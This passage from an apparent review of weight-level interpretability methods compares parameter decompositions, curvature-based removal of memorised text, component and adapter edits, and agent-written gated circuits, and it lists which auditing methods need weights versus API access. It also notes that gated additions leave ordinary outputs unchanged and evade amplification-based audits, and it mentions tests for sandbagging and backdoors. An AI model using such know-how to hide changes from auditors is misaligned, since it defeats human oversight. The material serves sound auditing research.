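A matrix can be split in many ways, and the weights alone do not show which split matches what the model does, so a method has to learn this from the model's behaviour on text. VPD learns it mainly from the final predictions. In a four-layer model, a change to a matrix passes through at most three more layers before it reaches the output, but in a model with dozens of layers it may pass through many more, and the training signal has to travel back through all of them. One matrix may also have little effect on the predictions, because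 each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and most of the information can pass a layer unchanged. Many different splits of that matrix could then give nearly the same predictions, so training would do little to favour one over another.

### One code for activations and weights

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, researchers at the University of Florida address both problems with activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). Like a sparse autoencoder, ASPD has an encoder that turns the activation at each token into a code, which is a list of tens of thousands of numbers, only about 32 of them above zero. A decoder rebuilds the activation from the code, so each number comes to represent a feature of the text, such as a person's name.

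The same code also controls the weights. Each number is paired with one rank-one component u vᵀ, which is on when the number is above zero and off otherwise. If x is the input to the matrix, ASPD estimates the matrix's output as

ŷ = sum of u (vᵀx) over the components that are on

It then trains the encoder, the decoder and the components together to minimise

loss = average over tokens of ‖y − ŷ‖² + ‖r − r̂‖²

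Here y is the matrix's real output, r is the residual stream activation and r̂ is the decoder's reconstruction of r. In practice, the researchers divide each term by the variance of the quantity being reconstructed, which puts the two terms on a similar scale.

The first term measures the error at the matrix itself, so the training signal does not have to pass through later layers. The second term limits how the matrix can be split, because each component has to activate together with a recognisable feature.

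Ideally, the researchers would have removed each component in turn, measured the effect on every feature, and penalised components that affected many features. With 36,864 components and as many features, they would have had to measure about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. Pairing each component with one feature in advance takes much less computation.

A component can then be described by what it reads (v), when it is on, and what it writes (u). This also gives a way to trace influence from one component to a later one:

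interaction = average of (amount the first writes while the second is on) × (u₁ᵀv₂)

If the first component writes twice the vector (1, 0) and the second reads along (0.6, 0.8), the second receives 1.2. If the second reads along (0, 1), or is never on when the first is, it receives nothing from the first.

VPD requires its components to sum to the original weights, and the output to stay the same whichever combination of unneeded components is removed. ASPD drops both requirements, which makes it closer to a transcoder. The researchers show that a transcoder for a single matrix is a special case of their method, in which the direction that switches a component on is also the direction it reads. Like a transcoder's features, ASPD's components may therefore produce the right output in a different way from the original weights.

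### Tests on three models

The researchers decomposed one matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They trained every method on 2 billion tokens. To check whether the components were interpretable, they used an odd-one-out test like that of Bushnaq and colleagues. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, had to pick the odd one out of five texts, so guessing would score 0.20.

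| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, ignoring importances up to 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with a local reconstruction term | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| VPD with a local term, ignoring importances up to 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

A judge trying to find the odd one out among VPD's components did no better than chance on Gemma and barely better on Qwen. Part of the reason is that many of the components responded to the same tokens. In Gemma, two VPD components shared on average 44% of the tokens that either responded to, compared with 3% for two ASPD components.

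Ignoring low importances, as Bushnaq and colleagues did in their own test, closed about half the gap between VPD and ASPD on GPT-2. It made little difference on the larger models unless VPD also had a local reconstruction term. With both changes, VPD was clearly above chance on all three models, though well below ASPD.

The researchers also checked whether what a component writes has the same meaning as the texts that activate it. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each matrix's output, found the feature that each component affected most, and had the judge rate the similarity of each component and its feature from 1 to 3. ASPD's pairs scored 1.02 points higher than random pairs on GPT-2, 0.30 higher on Gemma and 0.61 higher on Qwen. For VPD, the differences were 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17. ASPD's components also allowed more selective edits.

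### What made the difference?

A weak training signal cannot fully explain VPD's results, because adding a local term raised its scores by only 0.02 to 0.06. VPD's extra requirements may also make components harder to interpret. When the researchers required the transcoder's components to sum to the original weights, its score on Qwen fell from 0.60 to 0.36. When they instead required the output to survive random removals, the score fell to 0.22.

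But dropping either requirement from VPD with the local term raised its scores on the two larger models by at most 0.05. The researchers did not add the requirements to ASPD, so it is unknown how making its components more faithful to the weights would affect its scores. They still think the removal requirement is valuable in principle, since it should let people edit components in any combination.

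The choice of activations also seems to matter. The transcoder computed its code from the matrix's input, while ASPD computed its code from the residual stream. In Gemma, the matrix was in the middle of a feed-forward block, where the researchers suspect much of the residual stream's information is missing. Most of the transcoder's components there were almost never active. On Qwen, where this problem was less severe, the transcoder matched ASPD within the margin of error.

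### How fair was the comparison?

The three matrices were of different kinds. The one from GPT-2 was in the first layer's feed-forward block, and the one from Qwen was an attention matrix much deeper in the network. ASPD's lower score on Qwen may therefore have little to do with the model's size. One matrix is also a tiny part of an 8-billion-parameter model, and the test does not show whether errors would build up if ASPD replaced every matrix.

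A team proposing a competing method ran VPD. They used the same penalty on importance for all three models, although this is one of VPD's most sensitive settings. To check whether this affected the results, they also tried a version that adjusted the penalty automatically to keep about 32 components active. It scored 0.34 on GPT-2 and 0.20 on Qwen, no better than the standard version. They did not test whether VPD does better when it decomposes all of a large model's matrices together, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with their small model.

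Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also had difficulty with VPD. They used it to replace a single feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 small, but the model's predictions stopped improving before they were accurate enough to compare with other methods. A variant trained to reproduce the matrix's output reached the required accuracy. This supports the idea that the model's final output is a poor training signal, at least for reproducing what a matrix does. Yan and colleagues, too, were promoting their own method, so a test by VPD's developers or a neutral group would be more convincing.

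### The name-tracking circuit in GPT-2

A decomposition should also help explain how components work together. The Florida researchers tested this on a sentence well known in interpretability research: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues identified the attention heads responsible for this prediction, but not the parts of the weights that each head uses.

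For this experiment, the Florida researchers decomposed all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. They then examined the known heads one at a time and found components that fit each head's role (layers are numbered from 0):

1. In layer 3, a head at the second "John" attends to the first "John". One of its output components responds to repeated names and tokens.
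2. In layer 4, a head at "went" attends to the token before it. Its output components mark "went" as a word that follows a name.
3. In layer 5, a head at the second "John" uses one component that responds to names and another that responds to words following names. Together they direct its attention to "went", and the head writes a second signal that the name has occurred before.
4. In layer 8, a head at "to" receives both signals and attends to the second "John". Some of its output components suppress certain names.
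5. In layer 9, a head at "to" uses this information to attend to "Mary". A component that responds to female words then makes a woman's name more likely and a man's name less likely.

The researchers tested several of these steps by deleting components from the weights. In the layer-5 head, deleting the two components for names and for words following names removed the attention to "went". Deleting a similar pair in the layer-8 head greatly reduced its attention to the second "John". To check whether the layer-5 output component responds to repetition, they gave the model 60 random tokens followed by the same 60 again. The component responded more strongly to the second copy, and was one of the five in that head that did so most clearly.

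These deletions changed where the heads attended, but the researchers did not report whether the model then stopped answering "Mary". Instead, they estimated each component's effect on the answer from gradients. They found no component specific to Mary. The components they describe in layer 9 distinguish women's names from men's, so those components could not explain how the model would choose between Mary and Anna. The researchers suggest that using more components might reveal more specific ones.

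They also knew which heads to examine and what each was supposed to do. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would have to find the few relevant components among hundreds of thousands. GPT-2 small also has only about 124 million parameters, so the circuit does not show that ASPD can explain a behaviour in a model the size of Qwen-3-8B.

### Components with few connections

Yan and colleagues tried a different method, sparse weight decomposition (SWD), on models with up to 27 billion parameters. SWD approximates a matrix W as a product AB in which most entries of A and B are zero. The product is still a sum of rank-one components, but each component depends on only some of the input entries and affects only some of the output entries. By contrast, an SVD component of a feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 small can involve all 3,840 input and output entries.

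SWD needs only a small sample of text. It chooses A and B to minimise the average of ‖Wx − Ŵx‖² over the inputs x in the sample, where Ŵ is the approximation of W, while limiting the number of nonzero entries. A version that uses no text minimises the difference between W and Ŵ instead. Its approximation is closer to the original matrix but gives worse predictions when few nonzero entries are allowed.

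The researchers replaced one feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 small, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and in Qwen3.5-27B. SWD matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of the data. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, they then looked for the smallest set of components that preserved the model's performance and the smallest set whose removal harmed it. SWD's sets had fewer connections than those of transcoders or the local variant of VPD, including in Qwen3.5-27B.

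Replacing every attention and feed-forward matrix was harder. In GPT-2 small, errors accumulated across layers and the loss was 3.90. Training the remaining nonzero entries to predict text reduced the loss to 3.44. However, this training did not require the entries to stay close to the original weights, so the retrained model may no longer compute its predictions the way GPT-2 does.

A small set of connections may also be hard to understand. Yan and colleagues examined six highly ranked components from a task about comparing years. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to grammar or named entities. This is encouraging, but it is much less evidence about what components represent than ASPD's tests on 200 components per model. So far, the work on SWD mainly shows that researchers can find compact parts in a large model with little compute.

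### Splitting weights by how widely they are used

Another approach divides the weights into those that many texts depend on and those that matter for only a few, without trying to interpret each part. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* to separate memorised text from more general abilities.

Their method relies on the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier studies had found that a memorised example has high curvature, because a small change to the right weights can make the model forget it. But different examples depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, while another has a curvature of 100 on a single memorised text and zero on the rest. Their average curvatures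 are 1 and 0.1. Directions used for general abilities should therefore have higher average curvature than those used for individual memories.

To estimate the average curvature, Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC, the kind of approximation that Porrello et al. used to keep weight changes from interfering. For each matrix, they collected the activations going in and the gradients of the loss at the output, using about 20 million tokens of text. They found the main perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on of the activations, and the main directions u₁, u₂ and so on of the gradients. They then wrote the matrix as

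W = sum over all i and j of (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ

and estimated the curvature of each part as

(average squared gradient along uᵢ) × (average squared activation along vⱼ)

A part ranks highly if inputs often point along vⱼ and the loss is often sensitive to changes along uᵢ.

### What the model lost

Merullo and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. In the larger model, they edited two feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers. They kept the highest-curvature parts that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

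When given the openings of passages memorised from the training data, the original model completed 99.9% of them word for word, and the edited model completed 3.4%. For a separate set of famous historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method, which learns from examples of the text to be forgotten, reduced the rate to 6.0% for the training passages but only to 60.0% for the quotations. The curvature edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

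Some other abilities suffered too.

| Test | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

In one mathematics problem, both models correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original model added these to get 260, but the edited model wrote 220. The edit left the reasoning intact but damaged the calculation. The edited model also became worse at recalling facts, though it could still find most answers in a text. Recall of rare facts declined most. Accuracy on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed.

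The method therefore does not cleanly separate memorisation from reasoning. Arithmetic may depend on low-curvature weights because the model has memorised many sums, or because exact calculation uses specialised weights that few other tasks need. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right. They also warn that the deleted memories may return with further training.

Curvature was not clearly necessary for removing memorised text from the larger model. Deleting small SVD components in one layer reduced recitation to 3.0% for the training passages and 17.5% for the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. Curvature did better in the 1-billion-parameter model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit, compared with 39.6% after the SVD edit. It also did better in an image classifier that had memorised wrong labels for a tenth of its training images.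 Both edits reduced how often the classifier gave these images the memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%, but it gave the correct label for 66.5% of them after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit.

A backdoor that affects very few texts might also depend on low-curvature weights, but Merullo and colleagues did not test this. They used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, but an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would have no examples of it.

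## Can one part be strengthened, removed or rewritten without changing the rest?

For an input x, a rank-one component u vᵀ adds (vᵀx) u to a matrix's output. A researcher can strengthen the component by multiplying u by a number above 1, remove it by setting u to zero, or rewrite it by replacing u with a different vector u′. Each of these edits changes the output by

(vᵀx) (u′ − u)

The edit has no direct effect where vᵀx is zero, but vᵀx is rarely exactly zero. Suppose it is 5 at the start of an emoticon and 0.1 on ordinary text. The edit then changes the output 50 times as much at the start of an emoticon, but ordinary text is far more common, and later layers may magnify the small changes. Researchers therefore have to measure what else an edit changes.

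### Rewriting how a model finishes an emoticon

Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their small model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They had to change what the model does after it recognises the start of an emoticon, because a rule that always puts "o" after a colon would also affect times, lists and code.

In one feed-forward matrix, their decomposition (VPD) had found six components that respond to the first character of an emoticon and respond little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They edited one of the six. They kept v, the direction it reads, and replaced u, the direction it writes. The new matrix is

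W′ = W − (u + α o/‖o‖) vᵀ

where o is the direction that the model's final matrix uses to score the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting u vᵀ removes the old component, and the rest of the formula puts a new one in its place. The minus sign before the new component is there because vᵀx happens to be negative on emoticons. If vᵀx is −2 and α is 3, the new component adds 6 times the unit vector for "o", which raises that token's logit.

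Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects as the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions on two sets of tokens. The local measure covers the 20 tokens before and 20 after each emoticon the component responds to. The global measure covers tokens, drawn from the whole dataset, on which the component has no causal importance.

For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix. The training rewarded the adapter for predicting "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised it for changing the predictions on the surrounding 40 tokens. An adapter trained on 10 examples had smaller local side effects than the manual edit, but larger global ones. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better on both measures.

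The adapters' training relied partly on the decomposition, because Bushnaq and colleagues chose the training examples by finding tokens on which the edited component was causally important. A simple text search would have worked nearly as well for emoticons, but a component could help collect examples of a behaviour it responds to that nobody can describe well enough to search for. Still, running the decomposition would be hard to justify for a single edit.

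The manual edit was also the first one they tried. One more layer lies between the edited matrix and the output, and writing "o" so strongly may disturb that layer's computations. They suggest looking for a direction that raises the logit of "o" but has little effect on the last layer's computations, or training an adapter that can read or write only along the directions of chosen components.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, but it shows that a readable component can sometimes be used to edit the model. A developer with a few hundred good training examples would still do better with ordinary fine-tuning.

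### Removing the components that close a bracket

The same model predicts ">" after "< u , v" with 54.7% probability. Two feed-forward components in the last two layers contribute most directly to this prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues removed them one at a time and then together.

| Components removed | Probability of ">" | Odds of ">" divided by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 1 |
| One | 15.8% | 6.4 |
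| The other | 24.3% | 3.8 |
| Both | 4.6% | 25 |

The joint effect on the odds is almost exactly the product of the separate effects (6.4 × 3.8 ≈ 24), so each component seems to add its own contribution to the logit. Bushnaq and colleagues found signs that the earlier component also feeds into the later one. But if the later one had depended on it heavily, removing both would have had little more effect than removing the earlier one alone.

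After these removals, the model put more probability on other symbols, such as ")" and "_". Removing components from an earlier attention layer had a similar effect, lowering the probability of ">" to 2% and raising that of ")" from 7.9% to 27.9%. In both cases, the model still tended to close the bracket but could no longer select the right kind, so the removals disabled one part of the computation and left another working.

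Other removals were much less informative. In the last attention layer, removing every output component in the circuit except one lowered the probability of ">" only to 49.8%. Removing the remaining one almost destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this component mainly sets the typical size of the activations, which many later components rely on. So a removal can have a large effect because many other parts depend on the removed part, even if it has no special role in the behaviour being studied. All these results come from a single prompt, so a researcher would have to test other texts to learn what else the removals changed.

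### How well aimed are removals in larger models?

*Weights Read and Write Features* tests removals more systematically, on the same matrices from GPT-2 small, Gemma and Qwen as before. The Florida researchers picked a target feature from the separate sparse autoencoder they had trained on each matrix's output, used gradients to estimate which components affected it most, and deleted between 1 and 50 of those components from the weights. They then ran the model on a million tokens and calculated

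localisation = change in the target feature / change in the other features

They then divided this by the localisation they got from deleting the same number of randomly chosen components. A ratio of 1 means the choice of components was no better than random. They repeated the test with sets of up to 50 target features at once.

| Method | GPT-2 small, one target / several | Gemma-2-2B, one target / several | Qwen-3-8B, one target / several |
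|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 / 2.8 | 2.7 / 1.8 | 6.7 / 11.1 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 3.0 / 2.4 | 4.3 / 4.0 | 2.5 / 2.0 |
| VPD | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.8 |
| VPD with a local reconstruction term | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 1.1 / 0.9 |

ASPD, the researchers' own method, did far better than VPD on all three models, although the transcoder beat it on Gemma. VPD's components were no better than random ones on Qwen and considerably worse on Gemma. This may be because the components with the strongest effect on a target affect almost everything, like the one that sets the size of activations in the bracket example, so deleting them changes the other features even more than the target.

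The ratios make ASPD's lead on Qwen look larger than it is. For one target, its localisation before dividing by the random baseline was 0.053, about 2.7 times VPD's 0.020 but close to the transcoder's 0.050. ASPD's ratio is so high partly because random deletions of its components were unusually poorly localised, which gave it a low baseline.

A localisation of 0.053 also means the change in the target was only about 5% as large as the change in the other features. A removal can be much more selective than a random one and still have many side effects. The test measures only features at the output of the edited matrix, so it does not show whether the model's answers changed in the intended way.

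### Removing one belief from an adapter

Researchers can also split a weight change by training several related adapters and comparing them. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of six beliefs people might hold about themselves: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposites, worthy, lovable and capable. They trained each adapter on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. A language model had written the reactions from the point of view of somebody with the relevant belief.

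The training affected much more than the reactions. The researchers used a questionnaire in which each situation had six possible replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. On kinds of question the training had not covered, ten models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Models trained on "incapable" reactions also gave "I don't know" about three to six times as much probability as models trained on "capable" ones, even on factual questions that both could answer correctly.

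To find out where a particular belief was stored, Wu and colleagues split each adapter's weight change into three parts:

weight change = shared part ± positive–negative part + belief-specific part

The shared part is the average over all six adapters. The positive–negative part is half the difference between the average negative adapter and the average positive one. The belief-specific part is whatever remains. Suppose a weight changed by 5, 6 and 7 in the three negative adapters and by 1, 2 and 3 in the three positive ones. The shared part is 4, and the positive–negative part is 2, which is half the difference between the averages of 6 and 2. The change of 7 in one negative adapter is then 4 + 2 + 1, where the 1 is the part specific to that adapter's belief.

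The researchers estimated the parts from two training runs and removed them from the adapters of a third, to avoid simply subtracting one run's quirks. The table shows how often the model chose the trained belief, out of the times it chose any belief of the same sign. There are three beliefs of each sign, so chance is 33.3%.

| Adapter | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 51.1% | 50.5% | 49.8% |
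| Without its own belief-specific part | 44.8% | 43.4% | 46.5% |
| Without another belief's specific part | 49.9% | 49.0% | 49.6% |
| Shared and positive–negative parts only | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Removing the part specific to a belief weakened that belief, while removing the part specific to another belief of the same sign had little effect on it. Removing the belief's own part also barely changed the model's general positive or negative outlook. Llama chose a reply of the trained sign 76.9% of the time before the removal and 77.2% afterwards. This is close to what someone trying to edit a single belief would want.

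However, much of the belief remained. The removal eliminated only about two fifths of the preference above chance in Llama and Qwen, and about a fifth in Gemma. The part estimated from two training runs apparently missed much of what the third run had learned. This is a little surprising, because adapters from different runs changed the model's activations in almost the same direction. Different weight changes may produce nearly the same change in activations, in which case an average over runs would capture only what the weight changes share.

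The last row of the table is less informative than it looks, because its average has to be 33.3%. Without belief-specific parts, all three negative adapters are identical, and so are all three positive ones. Wu and colleagues did not remove the shared part or the positive–negative part on its own, so the experiment does not show whether a model's general negativity could be removed while leaving a specific belief in place. They also report the effect of these removals only on the questionnaire, so their results do not show whether the model would stop saying "I don't know" to questions it can answer.

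### When there is little to strengthen

A researcher who strengthens a part assumes that it already does what they want, only too weakly. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a case where this was false. They used Pythia, a family of open models with weights saved throughout pretraining, and sentences like the Mary and John example for the name-tracking circuit, where the right answer is the name mentioned only once.

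For a period early in training, Pythia models rank the wrong name above the correct one. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name above the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts, although its predictions on ordinary text were still improving. By the end of training, it was nearly always right.

The wrong preference came partly from attention heads that copied the repeated name to the output. Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with their averages over prompts without a repeated name, which raised the logit of the correct name relative to the repeated one by 1.09. Doing the same to 200 other sets of heads, matched for layer, attention and size of output, never raised it by more than 0.06. In a separately trained model of the same size, the effect was only 0.319, and the most effective matched set reached 0.316. The evidence that particular heads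 were responsible is therefore good in the first model but much weaker in the second.

A direction in the activations also indicated whether a name had appeared before. Removing it made the model slightly worse, and removing four times as much lowered its accuracy to 23.0%. The direction held information about repetition but didn't cause the harmful preference, so knowing what a part represents isn't enough to show that editing it will help.

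The fully trained model avoids the mistake largely because one head attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. Dahiya and Blondin traced this head back through training.

| Training step | Attention to the second mention | Direct effect on the repeated name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.7% | −0.005 |
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.338 |
| 143,000 (end) | 93.4% | −6.22 |

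At step 2,000, multiplying the head's output by 16 would bring its direct effect on the logit to about −0.5, less than a tenth of the final value. Matching the final value would take a factor of more than 180, which would also enlarge everything else in the head's output. The multiplication would not change where the head attends, because its query and key matrices determine that. More than 99% of its attention goes to the wrong words, so amplifying its output would mostly amplify information from those words.

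Scaling the head's whole weight change since the start of training would also alter the query and key matrices, but there is little reason to expect this to help. Amplification can only exaggerate a change that is under way, and the head's attention to the second "John" was falling until step 2,000, then jumped within the next 1,000 steps. Amplifying an early change did predict the model's later behaviour in the OLMo experiment described earlier, but training had already begun to weaken the refusals by then.

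Replacing the weak head with its fully trained version worked much better. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's query, key, value and output matrices from the end of training into the early model and left the other weights unchanged. They did this at three model sizes.

| Model | Accuracy with the finished head | Share of the gap in logits closed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 68.7% | 35.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 89.3% | 67.9% |
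| Pythia 1B | 81.0% | 40.5% |

The early model already supplied enough of the information the finished head reads to make the head useful. The rest of the gap must come from other parts that had not yet developed. Removing the head from the finished model also suggested that other parts contribute. When the researchers replaced the head's output with its average, the 160M model's preference for the correct name shrank by 70%, but the model still chose correctly on 77.7% of prompts. In the 1B model, accuracy stayed at 99.3%. Measuring only whether the answers changed would therefore make the head seem to hardly matter.

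### Writing a new ability into the weights

The transplanted head came from a later version of the same model. If no such version exists, someone has to train the missing computation or write it by hand. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, write the computation. The agent added new attention heads and feed-forward neurons to existing layers of small open models. It did not use gradients to train the model or fit any weights to the answers of example tasks. In 54 of 55 sessions, it left all the original weights unchanged.

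Nearly every group of new heads or neurons has a gate, which is a number computed from the activations:

new activation = ordinary activation + gate × output of the new group

The gate is built from functions that return exactly zero below a threshold, whereas an edited rank-one component still adds a small output whenever its input is slightly aligned with v. If the threshold on vᵀx is 1, for example, a value of 0.1 on ordinary text produces no change.

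One of the simpler tasks was adding two long numbers. In one session, the agent wrote 330 neurons and 90 heads into six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and they work as follows:

1. A head checks that the prompt has the expected form, by looking for the word "Reply" at a fixed position.
2. Other heads measure how long the numbers are and fetch the two digits for the column that the model is about to write.
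3. Neurons work out whether a carry arrives from the columns to the right.
4. The last layer adds the two digits and the carry, and raises the logit of the correct digit.

All ten addition sessions produced models that solved every test problem of up to 30 digits, although the agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits. A LoRA adapter trained on 25,600 practice problems solved 91.5% of problems with up to 12 digits, 13.0% of those with 13 to 20 digits and 0% of longer ones.

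The written algorithm can also fail, because it looks back over only a limited number of columns for a carry. In 444,444,449 + 555,555,551, the carry from the last column has to pass through eight columns that each add up to 9, and some of the models would miss it. Random test problems rarely contain such a long run of 9s.

The agent also wrote new parts for six reasoning tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, such as working out who holds which object after a series of swaps. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored close to chance on the swapping tasks, even when the prompt explained the algorithm, but about 99% with the new parts. Adding the parts for all six tasks to one model raised its score on the whole benchmark from 19.95 to 41.05, while a version with 7 billion parameters scored 35.

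Rivadeneira Quintero found no side effects in this combined model. On about a million tokens of Wikipedia text, its predictions were identical to those of the original model run at the same numerical precision. It also gave the same answers as the original to 15,845 questions from five other tests. By comparison, switching the original model from its release precision to the one used here changed its top prediction on more than 2% of tokens.

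This isolation depends on the gates, and the agent did not always get them right. Of 45 finished sets of parts, four had measurable side effects, and the worst changed the model's top prediction on 44 of every 10,000 tokens. Five more sessions reached the 12-hour limit without producing anything. During development, one gate opened at every line break and disrupted the parts for another task.

The gates also make the abilities narrow. The parts for addition respond to a fixed wording, "What is a + b? Reply with only the final number", and do not help with sums within a longer problem. When Rivadeneira Quintero reworded the reasoning tasks, most sets of parts still scored 100%, but one fell to 76.8% on the hardest swapping task. The agent also had help from its manual, which described designs that had worked in earlier sessions for multiplication, swapping and one other task. It had to design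 the computation itself for two of the reasoning tasks.

The changes that come closest to leaving everything else alone are therefore those designed to have no effect on ordinary text. They are also the hardest to find by amplification, because the logits on ordinary text stay the same and there is no difference to enlarge. An auditor with the weights would notice these particular additions immediately, because the modified model has heads and neurons that the original lacks.

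## Which of these methods need the weights, and what could be done through an API?

Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Llama or Qwen, but the developers of the most capable models usually keep theirs private. Outsiders use those models through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes text, runs the model on the developer's computers and sends back the result. The methods an outsider can use depend on what else the service sends back.

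### Six levels of access

An auditor might have any of the following:

- Text only: the auditor sends prompts and reads the answers.
- A few token probabilities: the service also returns the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position, such as the top 20.
- Full logits: the service returns a score for every token in the vocabulary.
- A fine-tuning service: the auditor uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the auditor questions the copy.
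- Activations: the auditor can read the model's intermediate results, and perhaps change them, while it runs.
- Weights: the auditor has the numbers themselves and can run, retrain or alter the model.

An auditor who has the weights, and computers that can run the model, has every other kind of access on the list. The other levels do not necessarily include one another. For example, a fine-tuning service may return only text, and access to full logits does not let anyone retrain the model.

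*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses broader categories. Black-box access means text only, grey-box access adds some internal information such as token probabilities, and white-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning.

The table gives the lowest level at which each method works and the number of versions of the model that it needs.

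| Method | Lowest level | Versions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | Text only | One | It uses only prompts and answers |
| Having a language model compare two models' answers | Text only | Two | It uses only prompts and answers |
| Logit-difference amplification | Full logits | Two | It can promote a token that is rare in both models |
| Diff Mining | Full logits | Two | It records the tokens that rose most, however unlikely they still are |
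| Adversarial decoding | Full logits | Two, or one with two prompts | It amplifies the difference between two sets of logits |
| Training on a few correct answers to expose sandbagging | Fine-tuning service | One | It checks whether test scores rise |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Fine-tuning service with a choice of parameters | One | It varies the share of parameters that training can change |
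| Steering, sparse autoencoders, transcoders | Activations | One | They read or change intermediate results |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations | Two | It averages the difference in activations |
| Adding noise | Weights | One | It changes the weights directly |
| Parameter decomposition | Weights | One | It splits the weight matrices themselves |
| Scaling a weight difference, SVD rank truncation, TRACE | Weights | Two | They subtract one set of weights from another |

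Even questioning a model can require some control over the input format. Scaffolded text completion, which did best in AuditBench, gives the model plain text to continue, so it can't be used through a service that accepts only chat messages.

A short list of probabilities is a poor substitute for full logits. Suppose the later model gives a word a probability of 0.5%, but the word is not among the reference model's top 20 tokens, the least likely of which has a probability of 0.01%. The auditor can tell that training made the word at least 50 times as likely, but not by exactly how much. If the reference probability is just under 0.01%, amplification with α = 1 raises the word to about 20%. If it is 0.0001%, the result is about 96%. Both figures assume that training barely changed the other tokens. If a word is missing from both lists, the auditor cannot estimate how much training changed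 its probability. In the earlier example of a passage about football, "cake" had a probability of about one in 1.2 million even after training had promoted it, so it would almost certainly be missing from both.

Amplification also requires both services to accept a half-written answer and continue it one token at a time, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 requests to each.

### What OpenAI's API returns

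OpenAI's API can return log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, however, this works only when the user switches off the model's reasoning, the working it does before it answers. Users can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, or in GPT-6.1 Sol, so in November 2026 an auditor using the API to study either model could get text but no probabilities.

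GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning. But Terra reasons by default, so an auditor who collected its probabilities with reasoning off would be testing a mode that many users never encounter, where it might behave differently.

OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026, it stopped admitting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. Since 2 July, it has also turned away those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to start training jobs. Other developers may offer fine-tuning for longer. Tessl, a software company, reported after OpenAI's announcement that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

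Comparing two versions of a model, even by their text alone, requires access to both. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Its API still offers two dated versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, but OpenAI will shut both down on the same day. Public releases are also imperfect reference models, because several things may have changed between two releases, and an auditor usually wants to isolate a single stage of training.

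### What researchers do with open and closed models

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 258 papers that used open models in ways that required the weights, and 137 that used closed models. They sorted the work into eight kinds of use. According to CSET's summary, five need the weights, two mostly need them and one does not.

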